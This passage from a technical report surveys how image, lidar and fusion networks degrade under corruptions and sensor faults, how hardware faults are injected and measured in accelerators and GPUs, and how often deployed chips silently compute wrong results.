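Researchers began testing for such errors systematically with Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, and damaged them in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise (impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values, which bit errors can also do)
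- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of the test set, known as ImageNet-C. The networks under test train on ordinary pictures only. For each corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates E at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the 2012 network discussed earlier:

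CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and given as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7, but it also made fewer errors on clean pictures, 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet, at 105. Seven years after AlexNet, networks had become more accurate without becoming much more robust, although some larger designs did better on both measures.

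The mCE measures average-case error and gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. It doesn't give the probability of failure on a road, because some corruptions are more common than others depending on where the car drives. A car in Arizona, for example, rarely encounters snow.

A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures how stable a network's answers are. It turns each picture into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for instance by gradually sliding, tilting or enlarging it, and counts how often the top answer changes from one frame to the next. For noise, it compares each noisy frame with the clean one instead. When the picture slowly changed scale, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. Some of these changes are probably trivial, since ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, that a car doesn't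 need to tell apart.

### Where recent models stand

Networks have become much more robust since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for Meta's image model with 7 billion weights, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. If the score uses the usual AlexNet scale, it is about a quarter of ResNet-50's 76.7. Accuracy on clean pictures no longer predicts the ranking well. Google's SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean pictures (89.1% against 88.4%) but has a corruption error of 30.0. DINOv3 is far larger than openpilot's network, so its score shows what is possible rather than how well the networks in current cars perform.

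High levels of noise still reduce accuracy. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise noticeably lowered the accuracy of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, from severity 3 upwards, and shot noise did so from severity 4. The researchers left out severity 5 because the damage often hid the object completely, so no network could be expected to identify every object correctly.

Blur and resizing seem to be a bigger problem than noise, at least for models that answer questions about pictures. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open vision-language models using 42 corruptions at three severities and seven simple changes, such as turning the picture upside down. Many models still performed well under severe noise. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding, severe darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while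 mild glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and is hard to notice, lowered them by 8.1. The worst changes, such as enlarging the picture by resampling, lowered scores by up to 34 points.

That 34-point loss is larger than it seems, because a model can answer many of the questions without seeing the picture. Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% with clean pictures and about 40% with none, so its worst loss of 33.9 points removed about 70% of what it gained from seeing them. Bigger models were not reliably safer, as the 30-billion-weight Qwen3-VL did worse in its worst case than the 4-billion-weight version.

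Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, studied the embedding, the list of numbers with which models such as CLIP and DINOv2 summarise a picture before it is used to produce an answer. Ordinary edits moved the embedding substantially, and accuracy fell roughly linearly with the distance it moved. An engineer could use this relationship to estimate, without labelling new pictures, how much a disturbance will reduce accuracy. Glass blur was again harmful, cutting the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

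### Dead pixels, dirt and broken lenses

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists what can go wrong with each part of a car camera. The lens can be scratched, dirty, wet, icy or out of focus. The sensor can have dead pixels, which stay black, or banding, which covers the picture with parallel stripes. The image processor, which turns raw measurements into a finished picture, can fail to correct colours, remove noise or sharpen edges.

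They simulated 130 versions of these failures on street pictures from KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, and ran six car detectors on them. The table gives the average precision of three of the detectors, in per cent. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by at least 70%.

| Failure | FastBox | SqueezeDet+ | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 89 | 88 |
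| Dirt, average of 36 patterns | 86 | 88 | 86 |
| Scratched lens, average of 16 patterns | 83 | 87 | 82 |
| Rain on the lens, average of 5 patterns | 71 | 74 | 67 |
| Rain on the lens, worst pattern | 38 | 41 | 21 |
| Uncorrected colour fringes, mild | 23 | 53 | 56 |

Scattering 500 dead pixels at random lowered no detector's score by more than about 4 points, although attackers have fooled classifiers by altering a few well-chosen pixels. Banding also had little effect. Blur did much more harm. At a level where a person could still make out the cars, no detector scored above 60%.

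One possible reason for the surprisingly large effect of colour fringes is that the simulated fringes also shift edges, so boxes fall short of the 70% overlap even when the detector has detected the car. Results from the two detectors that use a pair of cameras support this explanation. One still scored 80% for flat boxes under mild fringes, but only 2% for three-dimensional boxes, which depend on precise positions.

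Ceccarelli and Secci then put 17 of the failures into a driving simulator, where a network steered a car using one low-resolution camera. They ran 150 drives for each failure and 150 with clean pictures, 2,700 in all. There were four collisions in the clean drives, five in the drives with one dead pixel, and six in those with banding. Blur, strong noise, condensation and a broken lens were among the worst failures, even though the network had been trained on some blurred and noisy pictures. Most collisions happened in turns. On straight roads, the car completed some drives with an entirely black picture because it kept going forward and nothing was in its way.

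These failures lasted for the whole drive, which is realistic for a scratch but overstates the effect of a raindrop. Ceccarelli and Secci also found no data good enough to rate how likely each failure is, so engineers can't yet calculate the likelihood of a muddy lens the way they can calculate shot noise from a data sheet.

### Lidar, radar and motion sensors

*Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) tests several typical lidar errors. Fog and snow scatter the laser pulses, which weakens real echoes and adds false ones close to the car. A wet road reflects pulses away like a mirror, so patches of ground disappear from the scan. Dark surfaces may return too little light to register (an incomplete echo), and a lidar may pick up pulses from another car's lidar (crosstalk).

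Radar works better in fog and darkness but gives coarser detail. Its signals can bounce off a barrier or tunnel wall and produce a "ghost" vehicle where there is none, and other radars can interfere with it. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Their main problem is bias, a small constant error that accumulates when the car calculates its position from their readings. A bias of b in acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds, so a bias of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimated position off by 18 metres after a minute unless another sensor corrects it.

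Many self-driving systems combine cameras and lidar to find objects in three dimensions. Two benchmarks, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, test how well this works when either sensor delivers bad data. The benchmarks draw on a set of 27 corruptions, according to *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). The original nuScenes data come from six cameras and a 32-beam lidar, and ten kinds of object are labeled. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes how researchers use KITTI-C. They train a detector on clean data, test it on corrupted data, and average its scores over five severities.

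*MambaFusion* (2026) presents a detector that combines the two sensors. On nuScenes, it scored 74.9% mAP on clean data and averaged 68.5% under corruption, a relative loss of about 8.5%. BEVFusion, a well-known earlier system, scored about 61% under corruption. *MambaFusion* counts 20 types of corruption where others count 27, so its average may not be comparable with every other published figure. The new detector beat RoboFusion, another earlier system, by 4.6 points on average but scored 1.9 points lower in snow.

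Losing good lidar data generally hurts these systems more than losing good camera data. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found this for every model it compared. Lidar measures distance directly, while a camera system has to infer it, so lidar can make up for a bad camera better than the reverse. Having two sensors therefore protects less than it may seem to, especially in fog or snow, which affect both at once.

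### How realistic is the noise in these tests?

Most of these tests add noise by computer, often to finished pictures. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise is equally strong in bright and dark areas, whereas shot noise varies with the amount of light. Real noise also passes through the camera's image processor. Each cell of a colour sensor measures only red, green or blue, and the processor estimates the missing colours from neighbouring cells. This spreads one cell's error into a small coloured blotch. The processor then brightens shadows, smooths and sharpens, and each step changes the noise. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) criticises simulations that skip these steps.

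Simulated noise can be inaccurate in low light even when it is added to raw data. A common shortcut is to model shot and read noise together with one bell curve. *ELVIS* (2025) warns that this works in bright light but fails in low light. At an average of 2 electrons, for example, about 14% of cells collect none. A bell curve with the same average and spread would give a negative number of electrons about 8% of the time, which is physically impossible.

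The accuracy of a noise formula also depends on the sensor. *SNIC* (2025) compared computed noise with real noise and found that a carefully calibrated formula was accurate for high-end Sony sensors. For iPhone sensors, using recordings made in complete darkness gave a closer match, because they capture patterns that the formula leaves out.

For detecting people, the difference between real and simulated dark photographs may be small. Pais and colleagues compared the two using pictures that showed people of similar size. The detector scored 0.30 on the real photographs and 0.31 on simulated ones with physically correct noise. It scored 0.33 on pictures darkened without correcting the noise, so this simplest method slightly overstates the detector's performance.

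For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with a real camera, with the lamps on and off and at many exposure settings, producing 202,000 photographs. Training ResNet-50 with two popular methods that heavily distort the training pictures raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the real photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. An engineer who tested only on ImageNet-C would therefore have picked the version that did slightly worse with a real camera.

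The camera's settings mattered more than the training method. A standard ResNet-50 identified 86.3% of the original pictures but only 32.2% of photographs taken of them with automatic exposure. With the best manual setting it reached 80.1%, though Baek and colleagues chose that setting after seeing the results. The largest version of DINOv2 reached 84.3% with automatic exposure, about 10 points below its score on the originals. The camera photographed the pictures on a screen, which differs from photographing a real street, so these percentages may not apply to cars. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, but some of the photographs that the networks classified best were so bright that a person would struggle to recognise the object.

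## How often does a fault change the answer in tests, and why do the tests disagree?

Published figures range from about one in a thousand to more than one in two. In most simulations of image networks, 0.1% to 1.6% of injected faults change the decision. In one neutron-beam test, 61% of the silent errors changed which objects a detector found. Google expects its chips in orbit to make about one silent error per 3 million inferences (runs of a network on one input).

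These numbers mostly don't contradict each other, because they are fractions of different totals. Suppose 1,000 bits flip in a chip while it processes a billion pictures. 970 flips have no effect, 10 crash the program, and 20 silently change the network's raw output. Five of those 20 also change its decision. The critical rate, meaning how often a decision changes, is then 0.5% of faults, 25% of silent corruptions, or 5 per billion pictures. Converting one figure into another requires these counts, which many papers don't publish.

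### Four ways to test for faults

The tests also differ in which parts of the chip they can reach.

| Method | What a fault can reach | What the experimenters see | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change values in software | Weights and activations | Every intermediate value | Close to a normal run |
| Change GPU instructions | Registers, including those that hold memory addresses | The altered instruction and the output | Slower, but on a real GPU |
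| Simulate the circuit | Any storage cell or logic gate | Everything | 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than software |
| Irradiate the chip | Everything in the beam | Usually only the output, or a crash | Real time, but beam hours are scarce |

Injecting faults in software is the easiest test method. A tool such as PyTorchFI flips one bit in a random weight or activation, runs the network, and compares the answer with that of a fault-free run. Because the tool changes only values in the network, it works without information about the chip, but it can't inject faults into circuits that have no counterpart in the network, such as those that decide which calculation comes next.

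Chai and colleagues injected faults one level lower, using a tool called NVBitFI. It lists the instructions that a GPU executes during a normal run, picks one at random, and flips a bit in one of that instruction's registers when the program runs again. They found the wrong-address errors in language models this way.

Circuit simulations track every flip-flop (a one-bit storage cell) through every clock cycle, and the most detailed ones also track every logic gate. They can show exactly where an error went, but they are extremely slow. Manufacturers also keep the designs of their newest GPUs secret, so outsiders simulate older or simplified designs.

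A beam test needs no model of the chip. The particles cause faults in each circuit, including the control circuits, in proportion to its real sensitivity, but experimenters seldom know what a particle hit. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes an unusual set-up that let experimenters read a small network's full internal state during irradiation. Other researchers combine beam tests with simulation. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* draws on 70 hours in a neutron beam and 600 hours of software simulation, because a low-level simulation of such large models can take years.

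Another problem with software injection is that most tools treat every weight and activation as equally likely to be hit. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) showed that the real probabilities differ by orders of magnitude. A fault hits a random flip-flop at a random clock tick. If there are M combinations of flip-flop and tick, a number that occupies T of them has a T/M chance of being hit. Numbers in a slow layer stay in the chip longer, so they are more likely to be hit. In two small networks, numbers in the last layer were about 100 times less likely to be hit than those in earlier layers. A layer where each flip is likely to change the answer can therefore still cause few of the wrong answers if its numbers are rarely hit.

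The usual tools also assume that a flipped weight corrupts every output that depends on it, but if the chip reloads the weight after four uses, only four outputs are wrong. *Thales* corrects for both problems, adds faults in control circuits, and finds that faults reduce accuracy much more than the usual tools estimate.

Results also depend on what the experimenters monitor. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger for Belle II* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,442,840 bit flips in a network that filters data at a particle-physics experiment, and looked for stalls, timeouts and damaged data packets. Its estimates of the average time to failure differed by up to 78.7% depending on whether the experimenters monitored only the final output or also checked that each stage was still working.

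### How many injections are enough?

If a fault changes the answer with probability p, the chance that n independent injections all turn out harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly

p ≈ 3/n

Even if 3,000 injections produce no harmful results, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how often faults occur. At a fault rate of 100,000 FIT, it would allow up to 100 FIT of wrong decisions, ten times the car industry's strictest limit.

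When some results are harmful, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of injections with harmful results and n is the number of injections. Li and colleagues give error bars of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points for their 3,000 injections per component. With that many injections, a rate of 0.1% would have a margin of 0.11 points, which is larger than the rate itself. Measuring such a rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 384,000 injections.

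Choosing injections more carefully can reduce that number, because a flip's effect depends on the value it hits as well as the bit's position. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) sorts each layer's values into ranges in which a given flip has a similar effect. It injects most often into ranges that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict, then weights each range's failure rate by how often the network produces values in that range.

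Suppose 90% of a layer's activations are zeros, where flips never change the answer, and flips in the other 10% change it half the time. The layer's rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. An ordinary random sample would make 90% of its injections in the zeros.

Bires and colleagues checked *TreeFI* on ResNet8, a network small enough to test exhaustively with 9.4 million injections. *TreeFI* needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while an earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. On a larger vision transformer, *TreeFI* needed 72 times fewer injections than the earlier method.

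Bires and colleagues aimed for a margin of error of one percentage point for each combination of layer and bit. That is reasonable for a top exponent bit, which may change the answer in a large share of runs, but it is larger than most whole-network probabilities. They also say they did not examine whether single-bit flips are a realistic model of hardware faults. If they aren't, better sampling makes the estimate more precise without showing how often real faults change the answer.

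### Propagation probabilities for image networks

Li and colleagues' 2025 retrospective collects estimates of the propagation probability from several studies of transient faults. In the table, "circuit" means a flipped bit in a flip-flop or an on-chip memory cell, and "unit output" means a flipped bit in a number that a unit has just computed.

| Network and task | Number format | Place of the flip | Propagation probability |
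|---|---|---|---|
| NiN, 1,000 classes | float32 / float16 | Circuit | 0.0162 / 0.0028 |
| AlexNet, 1,000 classes | float32 / float16 | Circuit | 0.0038 / 0.0032 |
| AlexNet, 1,000 classes | 8-bit integer | Unit output | 0.008 |
| AlexNet, 10 classes | 32-bit fixed-point | Unit output | 0.0032 |
| GoogleNet / ResNet-50, 1,000 classes | 8-bit integer | Unit output | 0.003 / 0.0025 |
| ShuffleNet / SqueezeNet, 1,000 classes | 8-bit integer | Unit output | 0.007 / 0.0035 |
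| VGG19, 1,000 classes | 8-bit integer | Unit output | 0.0015 |
| VGG16, 1,000 classes | 32-bit fixed-point | Unit output | 0.0104 |
| VGG11, traffic signs | 32-bit fixed-point | Unit output | 0.001 |
| Two driving networks | 32-bit fixed-point | Unit output | 0.0012 / 0.00092 |

Between about one in 1,100 and one in 60 bit flips changed the answer. These figures don't provide a fair ranking of the networks, because the tests also differed in format and in where the flip occurred.

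With 1,000 classes, bit flips changed AlexNet's answer 0.38% of the time in float32 but 0.8% of the time with 8-bit integers, although a flip can do far less damage to an integer. Part of the difference is probably that most of a float's 32 bits hardly matter, so a random flip is usually harmless, whereas a quarter of flips in an 8-bit integer hit one of its top two bits. A flip in a unit's output also skips some of the earlier steps at which a flip inside the circuit could disappear.

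The definition of a wrong answer can also matter. Li and colleagues tried four definitions, including a change in the top class and the correct class dropping out of the top five. The choice of definition made little difference for networks with 1,000 classes, because a fault that changed the top class usually changed the ranking drastically. For a network that outputs a steering angle, the rate of wrong answers depends on how many degrees of error the testers tolerate.

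### A commercial accelerator: Arm's Ethos-U55

In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) simulated the real circuit of the Ethos-U55, a small accelerator that Arm sells for embedded devices. Outsiders rarely get to do this with a commercial product. The researchers injected over 2 million flips for each of three networks: the image classifiers CifarNet and ResNet-18, and the speech recogniser Wav2Letter.

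To get from propagation probabilities to a failure rate, they multiplied the chance of a flip at each place by the chance that this flip changes the answer, then added up the products:

wrong answers per inference ≈ P₁S₁ + P₂S₂ + … + PₙSₙ

Here P is the chance of a flip in a given flip-flop at a given clock tick, and S is the chance that the flip changes the answer. The result was compared with a share of the 10 FIT that the car industry allows for a whole chip.

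The paper's units need some care. The smallest version of the accelerator would take up a fraction 0.12 of a chip such as Tesla's self-driving computer, so its share of 10 FIT is 1.2 FIT. The paper prints 0.12 FIT. It assumes 0.3 milliseconds per inference, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ hours, so 1.2 failures per billion hours comes to

1.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹⁶ wrong answers per inference

This matches the limit the paper later uses (0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵), so the 0.12 seems to be a slip that did not affect the comparison. The paper is also inconsistent about the accelerator's error rate, which is below that limit in the introduction but at or above it in the results. Only the results fit the paper's conclusion that all four versions of the accelerator miss the strictest standard.

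An error rate of 10⁻¹⁶ per inference can still matter because the accelerator can do 12 million inferences an hour. The rate is this low because almost none of them contain a fault. In one set of designs running Wav2Letter, the rate was still around 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ after Tyagi and colleagues had added 15% more silicon for protection. That is about 3.6 FIT (failures per billion hours), three times the limit for the smallest version. The limit may be too generous, since it assumes the accelerator takes up 12% of a big automotive chip, a surprisingly large share for such a small accelerator. A smaller share would lower the limit, and the accelerator would exceed it by more.

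CifarNet, the smallest of the three networks, had the lowest error rate on every version, and Wav2Letter, the largest, had the highest. The most vulnerable block was the traversal unit, which controls the order of data entering the multipliers. The activation unit is almost the same size but far less vulnerable, because later steps often hide its errors. Software injection would not have shown this difference, because the traversal unit holds no weights or activations.

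Error rates also depended on the manufacturing process. They were on average 3.3 times lower in a 7-nanometre version than in a 16-nanometre one, because each flip-flop is less likely to flip. To meet the strictest standard, a designer has to duplicate the traversal unit and the weight decoder and use more fault-resistant flip-flops elsewhere. This takes 38% more silicon according to the paper's abstract, but 53% or more according to its results.

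### Two GPUs in a neutron beam

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, irradiated two generations of NVIDIA GPU at laboratories in Britain and the United States. The older K40 ran the image classifier ResNet and the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN. The newer V100 ran the object detector YOLOv3 in float16 and float32. The researchers tested the K40 with ECC on and off, using a beam narrow enough to miss its main memory. The V100's memory is too close to the processor for the beam to miss, so they left its ECC on.

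The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, nearly a billion times the sea-level rate of 13 per hour. The paper gives the acceleration as "8×" in one place and as eight orders of magnitude in another, and neither matches the measured fluxes. Each network was tested for at least 24 hours, which at the measured fluxes corresponds to about 2.7 million years at sea level. The researchers kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two neutrons would seldom spoil the same run.

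Crashes were more common than silent corruptions in every configuration. Faster R-CNN and ResNet had more than ten times as many silent corruptions as YOLO, probably because they use more of the chip. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues published only relative rates, to protect commercially sensitive information, so readers cannot calculate a FIT rate for these GPUs from the paper.

A silent corruption was critical if it made the detector miss, invent or misclassify an object. For YOLOv3, 21% of silent corruptions were critical in float16 and 27% in float32. For YOLOv1, 8% were critical without ECC and 61% with it. For Faster R-CNN, 5% were critical without ECC and 25% with it.

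The critical share of errors can rise simply because ECC removes harmless ones, even if detectors become no more dangerous, so the absolute numbers matter more. The paper reports that the total rate of silent corruption with ECC was "21% less" for YOLOv1 and 13.6% less for Faster R-CNN. The table shows what this implies, and what follows if the rates instead fell to 21% and 13.6% of their former level.

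| Number of errors per 100 silent corruptions without ECC | YOLOv1 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, ECC off | 8 | 5 |
| All, ECC on, if the rate fell by 21% and 13.6% | 79 | 86 |
| Critical, ECC on, in that case | 48 | 22 |
| All, ECC on, if the rate fell to 21% and 13.6% | 21 | 14 |
| Critical, ECC on, in that case | 13 | 3 |

The rates seem more likely to have fallen *to* those percentages than *by* them, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. Critical errors would then have stayed roughly as frequent as before, which fits the paper's conclusion that ECC removed many harmless errors but failed to reduce critical ones. Taken literally, the paper's wording implies that ECC made critical errors about six times as frequent for YOLOv1 and four times as frequent for Faster R-CNN. That is hard to believe, because ECC corrects flipped bits and stops the program when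 it can't, and neither action should create silent errors.

### One particle, many wrong numbers

ECC missed the critical errors because most of them probably did not start as a flipped bit in memory. Matrix multiplication accounts for 70% to 86% of the operations in these networks, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also irradiated GPUs that were running only matrix multiplication. In most cases, a single neutron corrupted several elements of the output matrix, often in a line or a rectangular block.

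A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 parallel threads, called warps, and a fault in the circuit that schedules a warp can corrupt all 32 results. The GPU also divides large matrices into tiles, and if the threads working on a tile get out of step, much of the tile can be wrong. ECC corrects errors that start in protected memory, which tend to affect single elements or lines, but it doesn't correct these larger blocks of wrong values.

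Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then used a modified version of NVBitFI to see which injected faults would reproduce the beam results in YOLOv3. With float32, flipping one bit in an instruction's result affected the network's output in 2.9% of runs, and setting a result to zero across a whole warp affected it in 4.0%. Replacing the results in a warp with random numbers gave a critical rate of 50.1%. When they combined four kinds of fault, the critical rate was 8.66 times that of single-bit flips alone in float32 and 3.53 times in float16.

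The combined rate came close to the beam's, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. The injection figures appear to be percentages of injected faults, while the beam figures are percentages of silent corruptions. The researchers also injected faults only on pictures where the beam had already caused critical errors, which may have raised the rate. And they used equal numbers of all four kinds of fault, although a real GPU may produce them in quite different proportions. The factor of 8.66 is therefore good evidence that single-bit injection can understate the danger, but it doesn't justify multiplying other networks' results by the same factor.

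Later evidence from a GPU manufacturer also casts doubt on single-bit flips as a model of hardware faults. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, over more than three million hours of simulator time. The defects produced about 600 million wrong values in 63 small test programs. About half of these values were zeros, often because a defect in the control logic had prevented a calculation. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number", so software that looks for those would miss nearly all the errors. Among the remaining wrong values, fewer than 40% differed from the correct one in a single bit.

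Tung and colleagues found that defects in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks. The wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth position. Exponent bits, which are the most dangerous, flipped least often. Uniform single-bit injection therefore leaves out faults that corrupt many values at once and flips exponent bits too often. The study covered permanent defects, so its percentages may not apply to a neutron strike.

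### Newer chips, on the ground and in orbit

In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) exposed the Coral Edge TPU, a small, low-power Google accelerator, to a neutron beam while it ran vision transformers, which compare all parts of a picture with one another. Larger and more complex models had more errors, according to *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* (de Laune, 2025), an account from the laboratory that hosted the test. Errors in the patch embedding, the early step that turns small squares of the picture into lists of numbers, were the most likely to cause a wrong classification, which is another exception to the idea that later layers are the most fragile.

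De Laune gives the exposure as equivalent to 250 million years in one sentence and 258 billion in another. The smaller figure is much more plausible. At the flux that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured, a single board would reach it after about three months in the beam, and a dozen boards side by side would reach it in about a week. A single board would need more than 250 years to reach 258 billion.

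Google has also tested a current data-centre chip, its Trillium TPU, as part of a plan for satellites that run AI models. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes exposing the chip and its server to a beam of protons, the main source of radiation in the planned orbit. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, a chip in that orbit would absorb a radiation dose of about 150 rad a year. The beam could deliver that dose in about 75 minutes at its lowest intensity.

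| Type of error | Average dose per event | Expected events per year in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption in the TPU | 14.4 to 20 rad | 7.5 to 10 |
| Uncorrectable error in the TPU's memory | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| Crash from the server's processor | 450 rad | 0.33 |
| Crash from the server's memory | 400 rad | 0.38 |
| Crash of the TPU system | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |

Lasting damage was not a problem at the 750 rad expected over five years. The memory began to show irregularities only after 2,000 rad, and the rest of the chip still worked at 15,000 rad.

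Agüera y Arcas and colleagues convert the silent corruptions to a rate of about one per 3 million inferences, which they consider probably acceptable for running models. The conversion assumes one inference per second. At 100 per second, the same chip would have the same number of corruptions per year, but the rate would be one per 300 million inferences.

Measured by time, the result looks less comfortable. Nine silent corruptions a year is about 1 million FIT. Even if only one in 100 changed a decision, the rate would be about 10,000 FIT, compared with a ceiling of 10 for a car's chip. (Radiation on the ground is far weaker, so a TPU in a data centre would do much better.)

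Training is harder to assess than inference, because a silent error can end up in the weights and affect every later step. At the orbital rate, a job running on 1,000 TPUs would have about one silent corruption an hour. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did not measure how much these errors would degrade a trained model, and they say the question needs further study.

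## How often do deployed chips give silent wrong answers?

Beam tests and fault injection show what happens after a chip goes wrong. The best evidence on how often chips go wrong in ordinary use comes from companies that run hundreds of thousands of servers. They have found that particle strikes cause only a small share of silent errors. Most of the silent errors they trace come from a few defective chips, which repeatedly make the same kinds of mistake, but only with certain instructions or data, or at certain temperatures.

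### Core 59

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* describes a case, made public in 2021, in which files were disappearing from a database. The system stored the files compressed. Before decompressing a file, it calculated the file's size and skipped the file if the result was zero. One server sometimes calculated a size of zero for files that weren't empty.

The errors looked random at first but became consistent when engineers reduced the job from a cluster to one machine, and then to a single thread. Core 59 of the processor always computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. It correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵², but gave 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1¹⁰⁷. A general test would have missed the defect unless it happened to include one of the affected powers.

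Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported similar processors at Google and called their faulty cores "mercurial". The defect may affect only one component of a core, so a small change in a program can make the core much more or less reliable.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a detailed study of 27 faulty processors at Alibaba. Nineteen made calculation errors. The other eight failed to keep data consistent between cores, so one core could read an out-of-date copy of data that another had just changed. Some faults appeared only at particular temperatures or under heavy load.

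GPU faults can be just as selective. *SDCs in the Wild*, the ByteDance study mentioned earlier, examined 23 defective GPUs and looked more closely at four that got matrix multiplications wrong. One failed only with 32-bit floating-point numbers and another only with 64-bit ones, while all four were correct in float16 and bfloat16. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, a separate ByteDance study, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the same small language model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong.

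### How many chips are defective?

In its 2025 post, Meta puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors. The comparison is inexact because Meta gives no time period for the soft-error rate, and a single defective chip can produce any number of errors.

Alibaba's figure is better documented. Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months and found that 361 per million could silently corrupt results. The rate ranged from 8 to 929 per million across processor designs, and newer designs were no better. Tests before the machines went into service caught 90% of the faulty processors. Regular tests afterwards found another 35 per million, some of which had already passed several rounds of testing.

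Google's estimate is almost three times as high. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at around 1,000 chips per million, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. It also estimates that factory tests miss manufacturing defects in about 5,000 chips per million, including defects that cause only crashes. The industry's target is 100 to 500 per million.

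The gap between Alibaba and Google may be due as much to testing as to chips. Alibaba relied mainly on the manufacturer's own set of 633 test programs, which Wang and colleagues know misses some faults. Google also investigated suspicious crashes and other signs of trouble. On one of its server platforms, these investigations found 49% of the defective machines, while testing just before deployment found 12%. Meta (2022) found 70% of its fleet's corruptions within 15 days using short tests that ran alongside normal work, but could find the other 30% only with longer tests on idle machines. All these shares are therefore best read as minimums.

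Operators also disagree about when the defects arise. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing, including weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and don't expect old age to be the cause. At ByteDance, pre-deployment tests caught only a quarter of the defective GPUs, and 40% first showed errors around a year after deployment. *SDCs in the Wild* attributes this to gradual wear from heavy use. The date of the first known error is weak evidence by itself, since an old defect may go unnoticed until particular data trigger it. ByteDance's better evidence is that error rates usually rose once a GPU had started to fail. But a manufacturing weak spot could also get worse with use, so the two accounts may partly describe the same defects.

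Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to their manufacturers for detailed analysis. In 36% of those cases, the manufacturer could not make the chip misbehave.

### From defective chips to errors per hour

Dimitris Gizopoulos, a computer architect at the University of Athens, points out on the blog Computer Architecture Today that the figure "one chip in a thousand" doesn't indicate how many wrong answers a fleet produces in a day. The error rate depends on how often programs use the defective part of the chip and whether the defect is active at that moment, so two fleets with the same share of bad chips could have very different error rates.

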